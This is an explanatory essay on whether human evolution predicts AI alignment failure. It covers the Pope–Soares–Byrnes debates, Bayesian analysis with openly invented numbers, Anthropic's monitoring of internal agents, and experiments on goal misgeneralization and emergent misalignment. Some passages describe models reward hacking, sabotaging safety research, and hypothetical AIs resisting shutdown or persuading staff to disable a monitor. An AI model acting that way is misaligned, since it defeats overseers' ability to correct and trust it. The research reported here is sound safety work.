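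AI that does AI research could advance faster than humans did, because it could build better AI that then does better research. Humans never had this feedback loop, since they could not redesign their own brains while culture was transforming their lives. Pope takes this difference as a reason to set human history aside and study AI directly. The difference also means that human history gives no upper limit on how fast such a loop could run.

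### Whether alignment methods would survive the gains

Soares expects alignment to fail during a leap in capability, while Pope expects most alignment methods to carry over. Pope looks at how these methods have fared when human researchers improved AI. He lists eight methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers supply the reward. He also lists eleven advances in capability, such as better rules for how much data a network of a given size needs and more compact ways to store its weights. He expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 possible pairs of a method and an advance.

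Some of the eleven advances would cause trouble for some alignment methods. RETRO, for example, is a design that lets a language model look up passages in a database as it writes. A team that switched to it might have to retune its training on human feedback and track an extra component when analysing the model's behaviour. Pope considers these ordinary engineering problems. The researchers behind the advances were not trying to stay compatible with alignment methods, so he thinks a deliberate effort would do better.

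He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. Researchers who have learned to interpret one kind of network may have to start over with another, which is one reason he puts less hope in that approach. He also wants people to measure how much advances interfere with alignment methods, and proposes picking one method and one advance at random, combining them, and checking whether the method still works.

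The 88 pairs provide little evidence about the case that concerns Soares, in which an AI discovers new things it could do and finds that its training never settled whether it should do them. Most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable, and a chatbot that costs half as much to train has no options that the old one lacked.

Pope regards the route through training data as riskier, because a model gets its values mostly from data. Changing that data could greatly affect how kind a model is, while changing the formula that adjusts its weights should barely affect this. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. He also argues that internet text is so varied that alignment methods would already be failing if small portions of it could break them.

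Pope worries more about feedback over several rounds. Developers increasingly use language models to write or select the data for later models. Suppose each model selects answers that are 5% more flattering than those it learned from. After ten rounds, the answers would be 63% more flattering, although no single round looked alarming. Pope calls such longer-term effects less predictable. He expects a limit on how far an AI can improve its abilities this way, since it cannot master a new field without gathering real data from that field.

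### Byrnes and autonomous learning

Byrnes disagrees with that last point. His 2025 review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution and AI training are too different for detailed lessons to carry over. But Byrnes thinks Pope describes only part of what makes knowledge grow. He argues that selecting the ideas that work and building on them matter as much as producing ideas and passing them on. Language models already take in ideas on a human scale, so if transmission were enough, the leap would already have happened.

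Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in a similar way, but it had a perfect referee in the rules of the game. Software that checks proofs can act as a referee for AI mathematics, but nothing equivalent exists for running a business or planning a military campaign. Human mathematicians built their subject without such software because they could tell whether an idea made sense, an ability that Byrnes calls discernment and that improved with practice.

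He therefore rejects the idea that the number of experiments an AI has run shows how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, the data needed to answer a question are often already in published papers, but nobody has analysed them well.

Byrnes rebuilds the comparison by replacing evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, she designs the human brain's learning algorithm and its innate drives, intending each person to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She tests her humans in Africa, adjusts the drives until people behave as she hoped, and leaves. Ev corresponds to a team of programmers, a human life to an AI's training, and the years of her absence to a period in which AIs work things out for themselves.

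When Ev returns in 2025, people still have all the same drives but satisfy them in ways she never pictured. They explore imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them or to change how they pay attention. People caused these changes themselves, by inventing things that gave them new options and so changed what they did. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. He would expect Ev to be even more surprised if she went away for another 100,000 years, so he does not accept that the leap was a single event that ended once culture began.

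This version avoids several of the objections to the argument from evolution. Ev has intentions, so there is a fact about what she wanted, though Byrnes points out that he can give her any intention he likes. Her method also resembles AI development more closely than natural selection does, because she chooses the drives and tests the results. But unlike human history, Ev's story is invented, so it is not evidence about designers. A real designer might have foreseen much of what surprised her.

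One reason for optimism is that AI developers can watch their systems, inspect their internal workings and correct them along the way, whereas Ev did nothing for 100,000 years. Developers may also be able to give an AI an explicit goal, while Ev never managed to give humans the explicit goal of fitness. Byrnes reports a further argument for optimism, that people can have preferences about things they cannot yet do. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one, and an AI that learned this preference could apply it to methods nobody has thought of.

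Supervision gets harder as the AI goes further beyond what its supervisors understand. Tests before release show how an AI behaves with the ideas it has then, and Byrnes compares relying on such tests to predicting humanity's distant future from a close study of people today. He is unsure whether an AI that thinks inventively about the problems people give it will also use that inventiveness to rethink its own motives. He leans towards pessimism but does not consider disaster certain. He expects the change to autonomous learning to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste that time.

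A commenter was more hopeful because progress seemed gradual. The commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed for initial training rises with the 20th power of the accuracy wanted, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much computation. If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can fix the problems they find before building the next one. The commenter made an exception for AI that improves itself, which could invalidate this reasoning.

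Byrnes answered that he meant AI that learns as humans did when they got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the brains they had. He did not mean larger training runs or AI that researches AI. He said AIs that build better AIs would be like early humans breeding more intelligent children, which people did not do. He argued that smooth progress in models that cannot yet learn as humans did does not show what will happen once they can.

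In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available models did not combine the three ingredients to any significant degree, though he expected this to change. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a scientific community can remove it from the next textbook. A model could drop such a belief only until its conversation ended, unless developers trained it again.

### AI's current share of AI research

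Developers now publish figures on the first of Pope's two routes. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic rates tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude reached this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large pieces under close direction. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area the company measured. Business Today's *Anthropic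 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

These figures show a rapid change in who does the work, but Pope's prediction is about the pace of progress, which can change much less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the time people need to review that code as the new bottleneck. If writing code once took half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of its former time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed unless the other half also became shorter.

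The oversight figures bear on Pope's condition that the inner system runs unsupervised. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Evolution had no comparable oversight. But people see only a tiny part of what the agents do, so the quality of the supervision depends on the monitors, and a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things.

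Outside evaluators have found AI's effect on the speed of research hard to judge. In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, criticized Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). METR said that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that the report's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Pope's upturn would fall in that period, since it requires AI to contribute more than humans do but doesn't require AI to replace them.

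The evaluators then got much closer access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it.

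## How much weight one historical case can carry

Yudkowsky counts humans as the only case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. One case is enough to show that a mind can fail to pursue what the process that produced it selected for. It is harder to say how much that case should raise anyone's expectation that AI will fail in the same way, because the human outcome may have had causes that AI training lacks. Pope thinks it should not raise that expectation at all.

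### Pope's rule

In his April 2023 essay, Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the leap in human abilities, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then we have no reason to mention evolution when predicting how AI will develop, even as an "illustrative example". He makes a similar argument about values. Anyone who knew that selection shapes a learning process, which then shapes a mind, could in his view have predicted that people would not care about inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). He concludes that people's indifference to IGF is no evidence about AI.

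Critics have disputed both of the rule's conditions. Kulveit doubts that anyone understands how human culture took off. The reader who compared long chains of reasoning to human lifetimes suspected that the mechanism may be reappearing in AI.

Pope illustrates the rule with a story about car makers. Their prototypes cannot yet carry as much as one strong person, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful cars will explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The car makers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" ran EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other companies can avoid these explosions by not fitting landmines, so they have almost nothing to learn from what happened to EVO-Inc.'s cars.

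Studying EVO-Inc. could even make their cars worse. An ordinary car's fuel tank might catch fire in a crash, but an engineer who relied on EVO-Inc.'s crash data would worry about fragments flying out of the wheels. The engineer might then put armour between the wheels and the driver, which would do nothing to stop the fuel tank from igniting.

The story assumes that the cause of the explosions is specific to one company. It doesn't assume that AI is safe, since ordinary cars are dangerous too. If EVO-Inc.'s cars had exploded because fuel leaked onto a hot engine, every other car maker would want to know. The two sides disagree about whether the human case is more like the landmines or the fuel leak.

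### Mowshowitz's reply

In his 2023 response, Mowshowitz objected that Pope's standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Past events nearly always have some cause that is missing from the present case. For example, the standard would let a regulator who understood why a bank collapsed in 1930 ignore the collapse because governments now insure deposits. But today's banks still lend money for years while letting depositors withdraw theirs at any time, so the old failure remains worth studying. Mowshowitz did not see Pope or other sceptics applying the standard to other subjects.

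He also thought Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap were too strict. He asked why it should matter whether developers create an inner learning system deliberately, and why that system must have billions of times more optimization power when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. Pope answered that his conditions described what it would take to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, and that he had not meant to list every way an AI could become misaligned.

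Mowshowitz thought even the clowns were informative, because if a major company really had fitted landmines to its cars and still led the market, people would have reason to trust car makers less. Pope replied that this assumes a common cause behind the clowns' decisions and those of other companies. He thinks evolution's results are no guide to how carefully AI companies will behave, because evolution is not an organization.

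In his most general argument, Mowshowitz imagined a history in which civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy for people in that world to have the same expectations about AI as we do. He argued that if that history would have been reassuring, the real one must be at least somewhat worrying.

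Pope considered such a world nearly impossible. It would contradict almost everything he believed about how optimizing processes gain abilities, so he could not say what he would conclude from it. Mowshowitz thought he could write a plausible novel about a culture that honoured people for spreading their genes. A commenter pointed out that being able to write a story about a world does not make the world plausible.

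### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what this disagreement depends on. Let H be the hypothesis that trained goals fail by default, so that without special precautions a mind usually does not pursue the outer objective that shaped it. Let E be the observation that humans do not pursue IGF. The rule is

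P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The numbers that follow are invented. Someone starts with a probability of 0.5 for H. She thinks the human outcome had a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. Her new probability for H is

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 0.76

She then reads Pope and decides that features peculiar to evolution would probably have produced the human outcome anyway. Selection could not act directly on what people learned, and our ancestors had no concept of IGF. She therefore raises the 0.3 to 0.9, and the result becomes

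0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) = 0.51

The same history that raised her estimate from 0.5 to 0.76 now barely changes it. Both sides can accept the 0.95, because if trained goals fail by default, one would expect people not to pursue fitness. They disagree about how likely that outcome would be if trained goals do not fail by default.

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope used the same reasoning with extreme numbers, though about the human leap in abilities, not values. As he reads Soares, the leap had a probability of about 1 if general factors cause such leaps and about 0 if they do not. Seeing the leap would then make it almost certain that general factors cause them. Pope puts both probabilities at about 1, so seeing the leap does not make that explanation any more likely.

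The calculation also helps with Mowshowitz's imagined history. The table gives the probability of H after each possible observation, starting from 0.5:

| Probability of the human outcome if H is false | Humans do not pursue fitness | Humans pursue fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, the probability of H would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.33 if humans had turned out to be fitness maximizers. The fact that they did not raises it by only about 0.01. An outcome that nearly everyone expected is weak evidence, even when its opposite would have been strong evidence. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case is some evidence unless the outcome was equally likely whether or not H is true, but his argument does not show that it is strong evidence.

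The result of 0.51 is close to a half only because the imaginary reader started there, so it doesn't mean that alignment has even odds of succeeding. If she had started at 0.9, perhaps because Soares's account of the attractor well convinced her, the weaker version of the evidence would leave her at about 0.90.

### Shared causes with different effects

Pope later explained that his rule was aimed at two habits. One is to treat the human leap in abilities as evidence that AI will make a similar leap. The other is to "rescue" the comparison after someone objects to it, for example by comparing evolution to the programmers instead of to gradient descent.

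Pope accepts that evolution and AI development have causes in common, if only because both obey the laws of physics, but he objects that the same cause can have different effects in the two cases. Suppose that agents trained by reward simply do what they were trained to do, without strange side effects. Pope thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most LessWrong users believe. If it were true, it would be fairly good news for AI development. Modern people would still behave differently from their ancestors, because their experiences have rewarded them for different things. The difference between ancient and modern behaviour is therefore no reason to doubt that reward works as intended in AI.

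Mowshowitz said he more or less believed this hypothesis about reward but did not find it comforting. He did not find it strange that a mind would abandon its earlier restraints once it had the power and knowledge to act differently. He thought people do this all the time in situations far from anything they grew up with.

Pope compared the relationship between evolution and AI to that between the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, since most facts are not evidence about each other. Mowshowitz thought the connection was much closer, but agreed that if the human outcome was inevitable, there is no reason to cite it and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so. In his view, people cite evolution because those mechanisms are not obvious to most people until they see the result.

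### Human learning as an alternative

In August 2022, before he stated his rule, Pope estimated how much different sources should contribute to our expectations about learned values and outer objectives. He gave about 60% to learning within a human lifetime, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, the ecology of microbes, game theory and machine learning results. He said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. He later wrote that he had learned more about why neural networks favour some solutions over others and had shifted quite a lot of weight towards machine learning results, but he gave no new percentages.

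He prefers human learning partly because it resembles AI training more closely and partly because it offers more cases. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have learned their values, each with slightly different reward circuitry and a different upbringing. Researchers can also observe and experiment on people today, whereas nobody knows exactly which pressures shaped our ancestors.

Billions of people are not billions of independent cases, however. If n observations all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide as much information about an average as

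n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With a correlation of only 0.1, eight billion people would count as about ten. Everyone has much the same kind of brain, so for a question about learning minds in general the correlation could be considerable. Pope acknowledges that humans are a tiny sample of the possible minds but thinks that the evolution of one species is an even narrower sample. In a footnote in 2023, Pope added that he does not consider human learning especially informative, only more informative than evolution, which he called "such a stupidly low bar".

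Either side could cite Pope's example of a person who refuses to wirehead (to trigger their own reward circuitry directly) because doing so would kill a relative. By the standard of *AGI Ruin*, this refusal is a training failure, because years of reward did not produce a mind that wants reward. But AI developers might welcome such a failure. If an AI had learned to care about its users and then refused to harm them in exchange for control of its own reward counter, its learned values would have protected them. The comparison is more worrying if safety requires an AI to pursue its outer objective exactly than if the AI only has to keep good values it has already learned.

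Pope expects that many people who could alter their own minds would recklessly do themselves serious harm. If so, an AI with good values might also need good judgment about changing itself.

Mowshowitz accused Pope of inconsistency for often citing similarities between humans and AIs as a reason for optimism, even though differences would be easy to find there too. Pope answered that we can learn something new about brains from facts about neural networks, and vice versa, because they share components that do similar jobs, and that the amount of similarity isn't what matters. For instance, brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, so a design that learns from less data must be possible. But his examples concern how efficiently a system learns and don't show what values it will end up with.

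### Odd values from sensible drives

Byrnes's imaginary designer, Ev, built human drives and then left people alone for 100,000 years. Ev had already appeared in a 2023 discussion of Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares had written that he expects AIs to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". He again cited human tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. A reader complained, much as Pope had, that this leaves out how people come to like ice cream.

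Byrnes did not find evolution a useful comparison here either. He used learning within a lifetime instead and still found Soares's prediction plausible, at least for the kinds of AI he expects.

In this version, Ev has a good reason for every drive. She makes injuries painful so that people will avoid them, and she makes sugar rewarding, especially to hungry people. Her humans still come to care, sometimes intensely, about the position of Jupiter, walking under ladders and which tattoos they have. Byrnes admits that with hindsight we could say she should have expected some of this. But she could not have predicted the details from the drives she had designed.

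Preferring human learning to evolution as an analogy for AI training is therefore not enough to justify optimism. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nevertheless draws an optimistic conclusion from the analogy with human learning. Its three writers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. The paper argues that what a person learns from is a good guide to what that person will value. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

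Ev knows the drives but not the customs people will invent, while an observer who knows that culture can predict the attitude from its customs without understanding reward circuitry in any detail. During initial training, AI developers are more like the observer, because they choose the data. If an AI later spent years learning from its own ideas, its developers would be more like Ev.

The lending example also concerns people's attitudes more than how they act when new opportunities arise. The medieval Church condemned usury, but merchants who grew up with that teaching still found ways to earn interest, such as by hiding it in the exchange rate between two currencies. Someone who knew their upbringing could have predicted that they would call usury a sin, but might not have predicted the exchange contracts.

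### Evidence or an aid to thought

In the discussion under Soares's post, another participant distinguished two ways of using evolution. One is direct implication, which means inferring that AIs will be misaligned with their objectives from the fact that humans are misaligned with evolution. The other is using evolution to help people notice how training could produce goals nobody wanted. The participant thought direct implication was weak on its own and guessed that most people, including Soares, meant the second use.

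The comparison with evolution can help people think about AI training even if it doesn't establish how likely trained values are to fail to generalize. A developer who reads about sugar and nutrition might check whether two things always occur together in her own training data. If they do, she has found a real ambiguity, and she can fix it without referring to biology. The participant likewise said that once the comparison has drawn attention to a feature of AI training, people can think about that feature directly.

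Someone objected that a comparison can only teach us about AI if the two processes share enough causes. Otherwise people are playing "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it because both processes count as optimization. An unsuitable aid to thought can also waste effort, as the armour in Pope's story does. In point 16, Yudkowsky uses human evolution as more than an aid to thought, because he cites the human outcome as what happened in the only known case.

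The reader who had complained about ice cream also proposed testing whether the comparison predicts anything about machine learning apart from doom. Others offered examples. A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, much as a species in a new environment may lose structures it no longer needs. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs tend to do worse on ordinary ones, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to lose out to other bacteria when no antibiotic is present.

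The reader replied that parallels are easy to find once the results are known. Research on brains had inspired useful designs in advance, such as image-recognition networks and training a system on stored records of its past actions, but the reader knew of no similar success for evolution. One of the list's defenders thought this test was unfair because a comparison might predict general facts well without suggesting any particular design.

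The reader also thought selection and gradient descent favour different kinds of solution. A small mutation can set off a very long chain of events as proteins fold and a brain grows, whereas gradient descent can only find solutions that a typical network can compute in relatively few steps. Something that is simple for a genome to produce may therefore be hard for a network to learn, and vice versa. Even the successful items on the list concern how a search for better scores behaves, so they give little support to a prediction about what the resulting mind will want.

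### Cookies and unfalsifiable theories

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on evolution instead of observations of AI. They say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could explain away anybody's good behaviour like this. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

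By Bayes' rule, if a kind coworker and a poisoner would both offer cookies, the offer doesn't help tell them apart. People trust the cookies because they already know that coworkers almost never poison one another. Nobody has a similar record for AIs powerful enough to gain from betraying people. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to help fill that gap, so the weight of this single case matters more to them than it would if they had many other examples. Barnett and colleagues prefer to rely on human learning and on AI systems already in use.

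They think a theory about a hostile superintelligence should also make predictions about weaker systems, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions functionally unfalsifiable. They don't need to see a hostile superintelligence before they take the danger seriously.

One commenter answered that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. A model that cannot plan a long deception will not carry one out, so its honesty does not show what a better planner would do. That is a fair point, but if the theory and its rivals all predict good behaviour from weak systems, then that behaviour does not count in the theory's favour, and the theory needs other evidence.

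Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that developers will have only one chance to align a powerful AI. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through similar intermediate levels of power. Developers could observe and correct problems then. No one did this during human evolution, so if such a period occurs and people use it well, the human case will be a poor guide to the result.

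### How human a safe AI has to be

Another commenter thought the argument about alien values was a distraction, because a single human who became superintelligent could be a disaster too. That person's preferences, probably selfish ones, would differ from everyone else's. Conversely, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI with strange values might still be safe enough, in an essay on how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity when he was about to take a job at Anthropic.

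Carlsmith agrees with Pope that a language model's early grasp of concepts such as honesty makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. He also criticizes people who worry about alignment because they often treat an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easier.

Bayes' rule does not allow this. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to alignment being very hard and expects an alarming incident this year with a probability of 0.2. If an incident would raise the 0.5 to 0.6, then a year without one must lower it to 0.475, because

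0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.5

A year without an incident changes the estimate less than an incident does, but it must still change it. Carlsmith allows that someone could claim to learn nothing from either and cite incidents only to illustrate a view they already hold. The incidents would then be an aid to thought in the sense described above.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to be fatal because a slightly wrong goal can lead to a worthless future if a superintelligence pursues it to the extreme. Carlsmith accepts this argument for an AI that cares about long-term outcomes and optimizes for them extremely hard. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, rather than one they could trust to run the future without human correction.

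For that purpose, the AI mainly needs to reject what Carlsmith calls rogue behaviour, which includes resisting shutdown and seizing power. It could reject such actions without first working out the long-term consequences, as an honest person rejects a lie. It might also have reasons that no human would share. If an AI leaves its monitoring software on because it is peculiarly attached to unbroken records, it is still safe in that respect, provided it does so every time it has a real chance to switch the software off.

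Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be fooled by specially altered images that would not fool a person. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. He also notes that people do not have exactly the same values and will generally resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they are not now trying to wipe each other out.

If he is right, the human case supports less of the argument for catastrophe than it first appears to. Contraception shows that people's drives were not aimed at fitness. An AI's drives could be just as far from its training objective and still lead it to refuse every dangerous action available to it. Judging whether they would requires evidence about particular actions in particular situations, and the history of human reproduction provides little of it.

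Carlsmith does not think this removes the danger. An AI with some long-term goals as well as its prohibitions may look for the nearest plan that the prohibitions do not cover. For example, an AI that will not switch off its monitor might persuade an employee to do it. Strange motives make this worse because it is harder to predict how a prohibition will apply in a new situation. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such AIs could be safe, but he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs turning down chances to gain power when they are smarter than humans and have alien drives. If people have to depend on early generations of such AIs, he wants to move quickly to a different arrangement.

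## What trained models show when conditions change

Experiments can help show whether an AI with odd motives would still refuse a dangerous action. Soares would expect a model's skills to survive a change of conditions better than its goals, while Pope would expect the model to keep doing what its data and rewards taught it. Many outcomes fit both positions, so the details of an experiment matter more than whether something went wrong in it.

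### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorizing a few routes, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

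For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It was following a proxy, moving right, which had always led to the coin in training. As with the tutoring program whose two inputs always agreed, nothing in the training data separated the intended goal from the proxy.

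An agent that runs right will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, so the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably at test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins appeared only in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent still learned to find coins anywhere.

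Researchers trained an agent in a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese at test, the agent still went to that corner and ignored the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position in training, placing it anywhere within a region around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

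Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, using one key per chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth fetching another key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this proxy partly because the game offered keys more often than rewards. They make the comparison with evolution themselves, noting that people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

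The researchers also found that two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies for one reward. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, instead of staying where the critic's estimates were highest.

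Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected an agent to keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal. Pope could point out that training had rewarded moving right in every level and that a small change to the data largely solved the problem. CoinRun also shows that a network can learn a proxy even when training updates it directly. But the experimenters built these games to produce the failure, so the results don't show how often it occurs. The networks also had no prior concept of a coin, whereas a language model has many relevant concepts before anyone rewards it.

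### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that nobody could predict which proxies a trained mind will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict them for agents in small mazes. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents to reach a second object. They presented each of the resulting 108 agents with 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes new to that agent.

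Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance of choosing the first object is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

so a lead of one point means that the agent should choose it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others.

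The order of training mattered too. After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red and taught it much less about the new shape. These results fit Payor's 2022 guess that what a network learns early affects how easily later training can change it.

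Brown and Young then predicted agents' preferences from their training history alone, using a model with a few adjustable numbers. The model also worked for types of training sequence they had not used to fit it. This is some evidence against the claim that learned goals are unpredictable, though these goals consisted of one colour and one shape.

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. A simple rule of thumb based on that result would not have predicted what Langosco and colleagues found. They trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time.

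### Narrow lessons with broad effects

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, meaning that they trained an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In this dataset, users asked for help with Python code and the assistant replied with insecure code without warning them. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this change emergent misalignment, and it is hard to describe as following a proxy.

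One explanation is that language models learn from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on harmful code strengthened a malicious one. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varied from question to question. They could partly predict this variation from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training.

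This result fits poorly with Pope's expectation that training mainly affects similar situations, because a request for code has little in common with a question about history. He could reply that the model treats harmful acts as similar to one another, whatever the topic. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite the result as a case where training taught the model far more than anyone intended. But it gives little support to their expectation of alien goals, because the model changed in a way that people readily recognize as villainous.

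Dubiński and colleagues tested several remedies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0% for that mix and to 22.3% for a mix with only 20% insecure code.

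In another experiment, the recipes in a dataset contained poison only when the dish was fish. After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have wrongly concluded that the extra training had removed the problem. This supports Soares's distrust of good test results, but the failures occurred on prompts similar to the bad training data, not in conditions unlike anything in training.

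### Permission to cheat

Betley's team trained models on examples of bad behaviour, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic first taught a model facts about reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score without doing the intended task, such as writing a program that makes its tests report success without solving the problem. Anthropic then trained the model in environments where such hacks worked.

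The model reliably learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks, pursuing the score as a proxy for the intended goal. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety research. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions applies directly here. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that developers who build large numbers of training tasks will not always notice which ones can be exploited.

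Anthropic also tried training with an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, for instance by stating that reward hacking is allowed on the coding task. Models that learned to hack under such a prompt showed less misalignment elsewhere. A likely reason is that cheating against the user's wishes trains a model to disobey, whereas a model with permission to cheat can do so and still be an obedient assistant.

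The same rewarded action can therefore lead a model to generalize differently, depending on how the model interprets what it is doing. This fits Turner's view that a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. It also means developers can influence generalization by explaining why an action is rewarded, which natural selection could not do because nobody could tell our ancestors why sugar was rewarding.

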